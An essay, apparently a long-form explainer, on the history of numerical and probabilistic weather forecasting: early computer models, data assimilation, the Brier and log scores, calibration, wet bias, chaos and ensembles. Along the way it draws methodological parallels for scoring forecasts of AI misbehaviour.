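Lynch also tried a slightly different version of the equation, which keeps a term that Charney's group had dropped. The term is connected with how f varies with latitude. With this version the four root-mean-square errors fall to 107, 89, 88 and 72 metres, and the computer forecasts beat persistence in three cases out of four, after previously losing in three. Anyone who rejected the method in 1950 because of its root-mean-square errors would therefore have been very close to a method that worked.

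### Into daily service

Sweden began regular computer forecasts in September 1954, using the single-layer equation. In July 1954, the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit, which issued its first regular forecast in May 1955. The unit started with a more sophisticated three-layer model.

They had some reason to expect more from it. The Princeton group had used models with two and three layers to simulate a violent storm that hit the eastern United States at Thanksgiving 1950. After some tuning, the models reproduced the storm's growth reasonably well, which the single-layer equation could not do. But Lynch calls this success "something of a fluke". In daily use, the three-layer model gave forecasters little help, and the two-layer model that replaced it also failed. The researchers had tuned their models to one storm whose outcome they already knew, and that turned out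 to be a poor test of how the models would perform on new weather.

The unit then went back to a single layer. White and colleagues report that this model also failed to produce useful forecasts at first, but was simple enough for the staff to find and fix what was wrong. They improved the arithmetic and had the computer prepare the starting maps, and by 1958 the forecasts were useful. The British Meteorological Office never adopted a single-layer model because its staff thought such models were inadequate. Lynch thinks this is partly why Britain started late, in 1965.

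More complete models eventually did better. In 1966 the American centre introduced a six-layer model based on nearly complete equations of motion, much like Richardson's, and the S1 score for its one-day forecasts at 500 hPa immediately improved by about five points.

The staff could measure that gain because they had kept score for years. The American S1 record began in 1947, before computer forecasting, according to Hirano (1992), in *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record*. Forecasters considered a map with an S1 score of 70 worthless and one with a score of 20 virtually perfect, and Shuman, who directed the American centre, converted the scores to percentages:

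skill = 2 × (70 − S1)

On this scale, 36-hour forecasts improved from about 30% in the mid-1950s to about 60% in the mid-1970s. The percentage measures distance from a fixed mark, not improvement over a baseline, so persistence would have scored between 14% and 40% in the four ENIAC cases. By 2018, 36-hour forecasts had passed the "perfect" mark, partly because computers now draw the maps of observed weather more precisely than people did in 1954.

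A long record can also mislead if the weather becomes easier to predict. The American centre had a good check against this, since it went on running and scoring the old single-layer model for decades. Hirano's monthly figures for 36-hour forecasts give these yearly averages:

| | 1976 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Old single-layer model | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Main model in use at the time | 35.4 | 24.7 |

The old model improved by only 1.5 points, so easier weather can explain little of the main model's gain of nearly 11. With little extra work, AI developers could likewise apply an old forecasting method to every new model alongside the latest one. They could then tell whether better forecasts came from better methods or from more predictable models.

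The forecasts that most people care about improved more slowly. Shuman reported that predictions of whether it would rain in Boston, Chicago and Washington improved gradually until the mid-1960s and then levelled off for about a decade. Predictions of heavy rain improved sharply around 1960 but hardly at all in the following 15 years. The amount of rain depends on a long chain of processes, and an error in predicting any of them can spoil the forecast.

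### Better starting conditions

Richardson's failure had shown how much a forecast depends on its starting data. Observations come from scattered places at irregular times, and all contain errors, while a model needs a value at every point of its grid. Meteorologists solve this with data assimilation, which combines new observations with a recent forecast. From 1977, the American global system started each new map from a forecast made six hours earlier and corrected it with the observations that had arrived since.

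The correction depends on how far each source can be trusted. Suppose that the earlier forecast gives 10°C at some point, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. A standard method weights each value by one divided by the square of its error, which gives the forecast a weight of 1 and the thermometer a weight of 1/4:

(1 × 10 + ¼ × 13) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 10.6°C

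Real systems correct all their variables this way and account for how errors at neighbouring points are related. The forecast supplies values for places without instruments, such as much of the ocean. Each cycle begins by comparing a forecast with new observations, so the model is tested several times a day. In 1980 the American centre added a step that reduced unwanted gravity waves, the problem that had ruined Richardson's forecast.

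Satellites filled many of the remaining gaps. Forecasters began using winds estimated from the movement of clouds in 1967 and satellite temperature readings in 1969. By about 2007 the American system processed more than 210 million observations a day, most of them from satellites. White and colleagues consider better observations and data assimilation at least as important as improvements to the model.

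No country can observe the whole atmosphere alone. Shuman describes a telecommunications network, set up by international agreement, that served all nations and linked Washington with Moscow, Prague, Cairo, New Delhi and Tokyo, among other cities. Governments on both sides of the Cold War therefore depended on each other's readings to make forecasts. AI companies have no comparable need for one another's records of AI misbehaviour, so they have less reason to share them.

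Forecasting centres also compare their results. An archived web page of the American centre's Global Climate and Weather Modeling Branch scored many models side by side, mainly with the anomaly correlation, which measures how well the forecast departures from normal conditions match the observed ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters consider anything above 0.6 useful. The page acknowledged that checking each model against its own map of the observed weather was a weakness. If a centre's maps had a persistent fault, its forecasts could share the fault without losing points, so a fair comparison needs a common record of the observed weather as well as a common score.

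### About one day per decade

The useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. Lynch points out that the 72-hour forecasts took 15 years to become as good as the 36-hour forecasts had been, a gain of a day and a half. In 1998, Lennart Bengtsson wrote in *From short-range barotropic modelling to extended-range global weather prediction* that meteorologists routinely produced detailed forecasts for more than a week ahead anywhere in the world. The gains cannot continue indefinitely, because small errors in the starting data grow until they spoil the forecast.

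Meteorologists had known the basic equations since the nineteenth century, so the main things they lacked were instruments and computing power. Four of the five developments that Shuman lists as the most important in the history of forecasting are inventions: the telegraph, the radio balloon, the computer and the satellite. The fifth is the discovery that storms are circular.

Alignment researchers have nearly the opposite problem. A developer can read every weight in a model and run the model again on any input, so it has a more complete record of the system's state than any meteorologist has had of the atmosphere's. But it does not know what users will ask, or which of the billions of weights matter for a particular kind of misbehaviour. Charney's group could predict the main pattern a day ahead from little more than the atmosphere's spin, but researchers know of no similar simplification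 for trained networks.

Researchers also had to persist with the method for a long time. Thirty-six years passed between Richardson's book and useful daily forecasts, and even in 1955 the computer's forecasts were, according to Morone and Gillis, "no competition" for those that people made by hand. Persisting was more reasonable here than it often is with a failing method, because the researchers could usually trace a failure to a cause. Richardson traced his to the winds, and the staff of the joint unit found the faults in their single-layer model by examining it. FitzRoy could seldom have done this, because he had no equations to check when a warning proved false. At least one recent forecast of AI misbehaviour has also failed to beat a forecast of "no change". Whether its method deserves more work depends largely on whether researchers can find out which part failed.

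## The Brier score and the probability of rain

### Scores that change the forecast

A forecaster who says "no rain" may think the chance of rain is 2% or 40%, and the forecast doesn't show which. In 1950, the year of the ENIAC forecasts, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a way to score forecasts stated as probabilities.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that verification had been controversial for more than half a century, roughly since Finley's tornado predictions. Critics complained that the forecasts with the best scores were not always the most useful. A forecaster could either ignore the score or "let it do the forecasting for him". Brier observed that working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather.

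Brier wanted a score that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He thought this was difficult, if not impossible, for forecasts in general, but he had found a way to do it for forecasts given as probabilities.

### Scoring forecasts by hand

Brier's formula works for any number of categories, such as dry, rain and snow. The forecaster gives each category a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Afterwards, the category that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0. The score P is the sum of the squared differences, averaged over all n occasions:

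P = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability given to category j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that category occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who is always certain of the wrong category scores 2, because each occasion adds an error of 1 for the category that occurred and 1 for the category that was forecast.

With only two outcomes, the errors for "rain" and "no rain" are always the same size, so this formula counts each one twice. Meteorologists now usually count it once, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

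Brier score = average of (p − x)²

where p is the stated chance of rain, and x is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. For an invented week:

| Day | Chance of rain | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | Dry | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 80% | Rain | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 40% | Dry | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Thursday | 70% | Dry | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Friday | 100% | Rain | 0² = 0 |

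The errors add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.14, or 0.28 in the original form. If Friday had been dry, that one forecast would have raised the score from 0.14 to 0.34.

Brier scored ten real forecasts in this way and got 0.19 on his original scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast would have been 30%, which scores 0.42. A forecaster who relied on a long-term base rate of 20% would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is the credit for recognising that the period would be wetter than usual, without knowing which days would be wet.

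### Why honesty gives the best score

Suppose the chance of rain is q and the forecaster says p. With probability q it rains and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second term, q(1 − q). The first term is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is q. Nobody knows the true chance of rain, but the same algebra applies if q is the forecaster's own estimate of it. Forecasters who want the best expected score should therefore report that estimate.

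Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use the word "hedging" for stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes. A scoring rule is proper if hedging cannot improve the expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One of them averages the plain differences between p and x without squaring them. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30%, the expected scores are:

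| Stated chance | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the Brier score did not square the errors, forecasters would get the best expected score by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. Users would then not learn how likely the forecasters thought rain was.

A measure of skill derived from a proper score may not be proper itself. Skill compares the score with a baseline, and Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that if researchers calculate the base rate from the same days they are scoring, the result is proper only in very large samples. Using a base rate from earlier data avoids the problem.

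Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper score calculated by averaging over separate forecasts can give all unskilled forecasters the same expected score. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, though neither can tell which days are more likely to be rainy. This is another reason to choose the strongest baseline, as they suggest.

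### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single score does not show why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, one groups together all the days with the same stated chance. In this invented record of 20 forecasts, it rained on six days, so the base rate is 0.3:

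| Stated chance | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Days × (stated − observed)² | Days × (observed − 0.3)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 1.25 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.20 | 1.70 |

Dividing the last two totals by 20 gives a reliability term of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.085. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate, and more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the score of someone who says 30% every day. The Brier score is then

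0.01 − 0.085 + 0.21 = 0.135

Adding up the 20 squared errors gives the same answer. Compared with the base rate, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.135/0.21, or 0.36.

This forecaster could apparently improve by saying 20% instead of 40%, which would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.125. But that group has only five days. If the true chance of rain on each day was 40%, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of rain on at most one of them, so the record is weak evidence that the forecasts need correcting.

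With more data, the split helps researchers decide whether a failing method is worth repairing. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, compares two sets of real forecasts for the same events, one Canadian and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts:

| | Canadian | European |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| Reliability | 0.048 | 0.063 |
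| Resolution | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Uncertainty | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Skill | 0.07 | −0.01 |

The European forecasts scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of the base rate because they were poorly calibrated, though they separated likely from unlikely events almost as well as the Canadian ones. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it would have raised their skill to 0.060/0.241, or about 0.25. That figure is optimistic because it uses the outcomes to correct the same forecasts, but a forecaster can make a similar correction using past forecasts and their outcomes. Poor resolution is harder to fix because the forecaster needs to learn something new about the weather.

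Wilson warns against comparing Brier scores from different sets of days, because the uncertainty differs between them. A poor forecaster in a desert can easily have a lower score than a good one in a rainy city.

### Rare events and the log score

For the same reason, *Forecast verification* cautions that a good Brier score is easier to get without skill when the event is rare. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance can expect a score of about 0.001. Comparing forecasters on the same cases removes this illusion of skill, but the Brier score still barely distinguishes one tiny probability from another.

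Suppose Anna correctly puts an event's chance at 1 in 1,000, while Ben says 1 in 100,000. Ben's estimate is a hundred times too low, but his expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than Anna's. Their expected scores differ by the square of the gap between their estimates, and that gap is less than 0.001.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper but depends on ratios:

log score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

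If the event happens, Anna's penalty is −ln(0.001), or 6.9, and Ben's is 11.5. Ben's expected score across both outcomes is 46% worse than Anna's. The log score is therefore better when the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 matters, as it would for a catastrophic failure.

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. This may be fair if the forecaster really was certain, but it is unfair if someone recorded the outcome incorrectly. Such mistakes are likely in AI research, where people or other models often have to judge whether an answer was deceptive. Unless researchers decide beforehand on the smallest probability that forecasters may state, one mistaken label could dominate the results. The Brier score is more forgiving because the penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed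 1.

Both scores need thousands of cases to distinguish Anna from Ben reliably, though the log score needs fewer. If Anna and Ben forecast 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens, in which case Ben gets the better score under either rule. With 5,000 cases, he would still win about 12% of the time on the Brier score and 4% on the log score.

### Practising in private

Brier's colleagues had been testing his score for several months on experimental forecasts of rain over six-hour periods. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more, and after 29% of those that gave a chance between 40% and 59%. Rain was more frequent after forecasts with higher probabilities, so the forecasters had some resolution, but they were badly calibrated. According to Brier, some of the early criticism of the score came from disillusionment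 at how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence.

Regular public probability forecasts took another 15 years. Stallard and the staff of the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office explained in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* (1965) that forecasters often used qualifying terms because they could predict rain perfectly only for very short periods. From February 1963 to January 1965, the office's forecasters on duty stated probabilities four times a day. In June 1965 George Cressman, who directed the national forecasting services, told his regional directors that "the language of probability" was probably the most practical way to tell the public how uncertain a forecast was.

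*Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) describes how offices in the western states prepared. From October 1965 to March 1966, six forecasting centres and 26 local offices issued probabilities that were "not for public release". Each probability had to be one of 13 values between 0% and 100%. Rain meant at least 0.01 inch of precipitation in the official gauge during a stated period. Every month, the regional headquarters compared the forecasts' Brier scores with those of climatology and sent the results to the offices.

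On average, the local offices beat climatology by 21% over the first 36 hours and by 6% over the next 36, compared with 14% and 3% for the centres. The local forecasters had seen the centres' figures before choosing their own, so their lead shows that they improved on those figures, but not that they would have done better alone. They were still overconfident about rain. In a December memo, forecasters were warned of "considerable over-forecasting" at the higher probabilities, and those in dry places were reminded that 20% was a strong statement where it normally rained 4% of the time.

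*Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) dates the nationwide programme to 1965, although the western offices were evidently still practising the following spring. Some forecasters and members of the public resisted the probabilities at first, but by the early 1970s, according to Murphy and Winkler, both groups seemed to regard them as an important part of the forecast.

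### What "30% chance of rain" means

Officially, the probability of rain was the chance of measurable rain at a point in the forecast area, averaged over all its points. Some people might instead take it to be the chance of rain anywhere in the area, or the share of the area that would get wet. Murphy and Winkler reported a survey of almost 700 forecasters, whose answers indicated that they often used their own definitions.

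An experiment in St Louis showed that even forecasters could confuse the chance of rain at one point with the chance of rain somewhere in an area. Over one winter, 14 forecasters estimated the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain somewhere in the metropolitan area. The second figure can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, because any rain at a gauge also falls in the area. It should usually be higher, since rain might miss that gauge and fall elsewhere. But in 685 of 770 forecasts, the forecasters gave the area the same chance as the gauge they thought most likely to get rain, and in 59 they gave it a lower one.

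AI developers could easily have the same problem. "A 1% chance of deception" might refer to one answer, one conversation or one user over a year. A model that seldom deceives anyone in a single conversation may still deceive many of its daily users over a year.

### Calibration and wet bias

With practice, the official forecasters became well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American results that weather forecasters could state reliable probabilities. A 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), called weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and said they typically had several years' experience assessing probabilities.

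Bickel, Floehr and Kim ran a much larger check in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, using almost 13 million forecasts collected between 2008 and 2010. Of these, 1.4 million came from the National Weather Service, the successor to the Weather Bureau. The Weather Service's one-day forecasts had a skill of 0.47 in the cooler half of the year and 0.36 in the warmer half. Most of its stated probabilities were not calibrated by a strict statistical test, and on average it slightly underforecast rain.

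These errors were less serious than the test suggests. With hundreds of thousands of forecasts, a test can detect very small departures from perfect calibration. The service's website also usually left out probabilities below 20%, and the researchers counted the missing values as 0%. When Bickel and colleagues split the skill into its parts, the gain from resolution was about ten times the loss from miscalibration.

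Commercial forecasts had a different fault, a tendency to overstate the chance of rain that is often called wet bias. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* covers 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations from November 2004 to January 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The bias was worse in summer, when the average same-day forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time. Probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

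The 20% forecasts show how much this worsened the Brier score. If the channel had forecast 5.5% on those days, its expected score would have been 0.055 × 0.945, or 0.052. Forecasting 20% added (0.2 − 0.055)², or 0.021, which made the score about 40% worse.

Bickel and Kim suspected that the forecasters' software caused the wet bias, although a broadcaster also has an obvious motive for it, because viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected dry weather. The forecasters edited the probabilities only indirectly. They changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to match. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all these probabilities as nearly equivalent.

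The Weather Channel also deliberately avoided saying 50%, because it believed that people would take this as an admission of ignorance. But where it rains on about 20% of days, a 50% forecast is informative. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which human forecasters rarely edited, most often gave a 0% or 60% chance of rain and did worse than climatology. Weather is harder to predict that far ahead, but a forecaster who knows little can still be well calibrated by staying close to the base rate.

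By the time of the later study, the channel's average bias was small, though it still avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Because the probabilities were public, outsiders were able to find these faults by comparing the forecasts with rainfall records. A meteorologist at the channel helped them understand how it made its forecasts.

### Honest, accurate and useful

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency means that the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality means that it matches what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions. A proper score rewards consistency and measures quality, but not value. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is very accurate but almost useless.

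A forecast's value depends on what the user stands to lose. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, people benefit most if they take precautions whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A builder who can spend $100 on covers to prevent $1,000 of rain damage should use them whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Wet bias would mislead this builder into spending $100 to avoid an average loss of $55 on a day when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain.

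Even among perfectly calibrated forecasters, the one with the better Brier score may be less useful to a particular person. Suppose that it rains on 26 of 100 days, and that two forecasters have these records:

| | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% on 80 days (8 wet), 90% on 20 days (18 wet) | 0.09 |
| Second forecaster | 0% on 48 days (none wet), 50% on 52 days (26 wet) | 0.13 |

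If covers cost only $50, the builder should use them whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. The first forecaster never gives a chance that low, so the builder uses covers on all 100 days and spends $5,000. With the second, the builder can safely leave them off on 48 days and spends $2,600. The first forecaster would be more useful to someone whose precautions are expensive and who therefore acts only when rain is very likely.

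An AI developer deciding whether to release a model may be in the builder's position, if the losses from a delay are small compared with the harm it could prevent. The developer then mainly needs forecasts that distinguish a very low risk from a fairly low one, and the average score over all forecasts may be a poor measure of how well they do this.

*Forecast verification* suggests that forecasters may be justified in predicting some rare events too often, such as fog at airports, when missing one would have serious consequences. That makes sense for yes-or-no forecasts, but forecasters who can state probabilities can honestly say 10% and let the airport decide whether that is enough to act on. Exaggerating the probability would help the most cautious users but make the forecast worse for everyone else.

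### Scoring predictions about AI

Alignment researchers can adopt most of this directly, and some already use Brier scores for forecasts of misalignment. They first need to state probabilities for events that somebody can check. Nobody can score the forecast "The model will rarely deceive users," but a researcher could give a 20% chance that reviewers following written instructions will find deception in at least five of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. The threshold of five is as arbitrary as 0.01 inch of rain, but setting it in advance defines what will count.

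Researchers should also choose the scoring rule and the baseline before they see any outcomes. The log score and the Brier score can rank the same forecasters differently, so someone who chooses between them afterwards can decide which forecaster wins. If developers publish the forecasts and the outcomes, other people can still calculate any score they prefer.

Alignment researchers would find the number of cases hardest to copy. Most of the western offices made forecasts for five periods four times a day, and each accumulated about 3,600 in six months. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls the field unique in having such large sets of evaluated probability forecasts. An AI company releases only a few major models a year. It can ask hundreds of narrow questions about each one, but the answers are not independent, because a single mistaken assumption about a model could cause errors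 in many forecasts at once. Weather forecasts for neighbouring hours and towns have the same problem, but meteorologists get new weather every few days. Alignment researchers should therefore report how many different models they have tested their forecasts on, as well as how many questions they asked.

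## Ensemble forecasts

### A rounding error

In the 1950s, computers also led meteorologists to try forecasting without physics. To predict tomorrow's temperature in New York, they might add up today's temperature in Chicago, yesterday's humidity in St Louis and other readings, each multiplied by a constant that had worked well in the past. Some believed that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had proved such formulas could match any other method, including physics-based computer forecasts.

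Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted this and proposed a test in 1956. He would create artificial weather by solving a small set of equations on a computer, then look for the best formula of this kind to predict it. Running the program again would predict the artificial weather perfectly, so if the formulas were as good as any other method, they would have to be perfect too.

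The test required simulated weather that never repeated. Lorenz's early models settled into a steady state or a regular cycle, and a formula can predict a regular cycle perfectly by copying the previous cycle. He eventually found a set of 12 equations whose solutions did not repeat, and the formulas predicted them poorly.

That answered Lorenz's question, but he then wanted to examine part of the run more closely. In *The Essence of Chaos* (2005), he recalled typing in a line of numbers from an earlier printout, restarting the computer and going for coffee. When he returned an hour later, the computer had simulated about two months, and the weather looked nothing like that in the earlier run.

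Lorenz suspected a faulty valve in the computer, but the two runs had agreed at first, and then the difference between them doubled about every four days. He had started the second run from a printout that gave only three decimal places, while the computer had been working with more. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so at this rate an error of 0.001 becomes an error of about 1 after 40 days.

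### Three equations

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz showed the same behaviour in a much simpler system, which he had adapted from Barry Saltzman's model of a fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X represents how strongly the fluid circulates, and Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The equations contain no randomness, yet the fluid reverses direction at irregular intervals.

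Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the height of the next. He turned this into a simple rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If a number is below 0.5, double it. If it is above 0.5, double it and subtract the result from 2. Here are two sequences that follow the rule from slightly different starting points:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Difference |
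|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.270 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.720 | 0.656 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.512 |

The difference between the two sequences doubles at every step until it is about as large as it can get. After that, neither sequence is useful for predicting the other. Starting with a difference ten times smaller would delay this by only three or four steps.

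Lorenz also argued more generally that small differences must grow in any system of this kind that stays within fixed bounds and never repeats itself. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before, and if small differences did not grow, it would then go on to repeat its past.

He was less sure that this applied to the atmosphere, because nobody has watched it long enough to be certain that it never repeats. But he pointed out that if two past states had looked the same to every instrument and then developed differently, no method relying on those observations could have forecast both correctly. Richardson's colleagues, with their index of old weather maps, would have had the same problem even with a perfect match.

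### About two weeks

Lorenz's equations did not show how soon real forecasts must fail, and he wrote that it could be a few days or a few centuries. In 1966 a panel that included Jule Charney, who had led the first computer forecasts, estimated this from models of the global atmosphere. It compared runs with slightly different starting temperatures and found that errors took about five days to double in the most realistic model.

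Suppose today's temperature map is wrong by 1 degree on average, and two maps chosen at random from the same season differ by 8 degrees. If the error doubled every five days, it would reach 8 degrees after 15 days, and the forecast would be no better than a random map. The panel put the limit for useful forecasts at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes the two-week limit as a reasonable extrapolation from early models, not a law of physics. Other estimates from the 1960s reached three weeks. In one of the models, forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere became worthless after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error.

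A more recent experiment suggests that the limit might be longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took GraphCast, a weather model that learns from past data, and adjusted its starting states for 2020 until its forecasts fitted the weather that had followed. The adjusted forecasts had some skill for 33 days, but nobody could have issued them at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the outcome. The adjusted starting states cut GraphCast's error at ten days by 86%, while the largest reduction in another model's error was 21%, so much of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

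### From one forecast to many

Two weeks is also only an average. According to *Ensemble forecasting* (2006), a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, a forecast may stay accurate for a week or longer on some days and fail after three days on others. Forecasters would like to know in advance how long each forecast will stay accurate.

*Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) credits Eric Eady with first objecting, in the early 1950s, to forecasts that ignored uncertainty about the starting state. In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed forecasting probabilities instead of a single outcome. He derived equations for the average value of each quantity in a model and for how errors in different quantities vary together. Lorenz's three-variable system needs nine of these equations, and a model with a million variables would need about 500 billion.

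In 1974 C. E. Leith proposed something cheaper, which was to run an ordinary model several times from slightly different starting states. Meteorologists call such a set of forecasts an ensemble and each forecast a member. Leith calculated what they would gain by averaging the members. At very long range, when a forecast has lost all connection with the real weather, its mean squared error is twice that of climatology, because the forecast and the weather each vary independently around normal conditions. For the average of m members the figure is lower:

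error of the average = (1 + 1/m) × error of climatology

The average of an eight-member ensemble is only 12.5% worse than climatology. Leith suggested that eight members might be enough for a good average, though estimating the uncertainty could take more.

However, averaging can hide dangerous weather. If one run in eight contains a violent storm, the average may show only a breezy day. Counting the runs with a storm preserves the warning. In November 1985 the Met Office began using seven runs to estimate probabilities for the month ahead. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, believes this was the first real-time system of its kind. He had helped build it, and later helped develop the ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

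Some meteorologists saw little need for ensembles in forecasts of up to ten days, which fell within the two-week limit. They preferred to use the computer time to make a single forecast as good as possible, and expected this to gradually eliminate the occasional serious failure.

### The storm of October 1987

On the night of 15 October 1987, a storm that forecasters had not properly predicted struck southern England. It killed 22 people and brought gusts of more than 100 miles per hour, according to the Met Office's *30th Anniversary of the 1987 Storm*. The Met Office's *The Great Storm of 1987* estimates that such extreme winds occur over land in the south and south-east only once in 200 years. The next morning, a BBC presenter complained to the forecaster on duty about the forecast.

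Palmer uses the storm as an example of small errors growing explosively. He thinks a better model would not have removed the problem, and might have made it worse by representing the instability more accurately. Some researchers at the time were trying to predict how accurate each forecast would be, but Palmer thinks this would have been of limited use, because someone who knows that a forecast of mild weather is unreliable still has no particular reason to prepare for a hurricane-force wind.

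An ensemble can show less likely outcomes as well as the most likely one. If five of 50 members had produced the storm, the forecast would have given it a 10% chance. If such winds occur once in 200 years, their chance on an ordinary day is about 1 in 73,000, so the forecast chance would have been more than 7,000 times higher than usual. "No storm" would still have been the most likely outcome, but anyone who could protect people or property cheaply would have had good reason to act.

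*Reanalysis and reforecast of three major European storms of the 20th century*, a later ECMWF study, used single forecasts and ensembles to reforecast the 1987 storm and two earlier ones, which struck the Netherlands in 1953 and Hamburg in 1962. For the two earlier storms, many ensemble members contained a realistic storm, so the forecasts depended little on the exact starting state.

The 1987 storm was harder to judge. A high-resolution version of the model predicted its track and strength well up to four days ahead, though at four days the timing was off by 12 hours. Yet even recent versions underestimated the storm's severity just 12 to 24 hours ahead. A forecaster with only one run could not have known whether to believe it.

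These reruns are weaker evidence for ensembles than they may appear. All three storms happened, so the study cannot show how many false alarms the same system would have given on quieter nights. Forecasters can measure that only by running ensembles every day and comparing the forecasts with the weather that follows.

### Making an ensemble

In late 1992, the American centre and the European centre (ECMWF) introduced ensembles for forecasting the days ahead. ECMWF made them part of its daily routine in May 1994, according to Sivillo et al. (1997). *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) reports that ECMWF had been running 51 members twice a day since March 2003.

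To make an ensemble, forecasters first alter the starting state by amounts comparable to its likely errors. Adding random noise, the obvious method, does not work well. When Tony Hollingsworth tried it at ECMWF, the model smoothed the noise away and the forecasts did not spread apart, whereas small errors in the real atmosphere would have grown.

ECMWF searches for the alterations to a forecast's starting conditions that will grow fastest over the next two days. In a model with only two numbers, for example, an error in the first number might halve over that time, while an error in the second also halves but adds twice its original size to the first. An error of 1 in the first number would then shrink to 0.5, while an error of 1 in the second would produce an error of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An ensemble that altered only the first number would give forecasters false confidence.

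The American centre used another method, called breeding. It added a small disturbance, let it grow in the model, shrank it back to its original size and repeated the process, so that the fastest-growing patterns eventually dominated.

The forecasters then run the model from every altered state and count the members in which an event occurs. If 15 of 50 members have rain in London on Saturday, the simplest forecast is a 30% chance of rain. This is a first estimate, because the share may be badly calibrated.

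### Spread against error

The spread of an ensemble is the typical distance between its members and their average. In a good ensemble, the real weather should behave like one more member, so the typical error of the average should be about the same as the spread. A single day supplies only one outcome, so to test this, forecasters have to collect many days with a similar spread and compare that spread with the typical error on those days.

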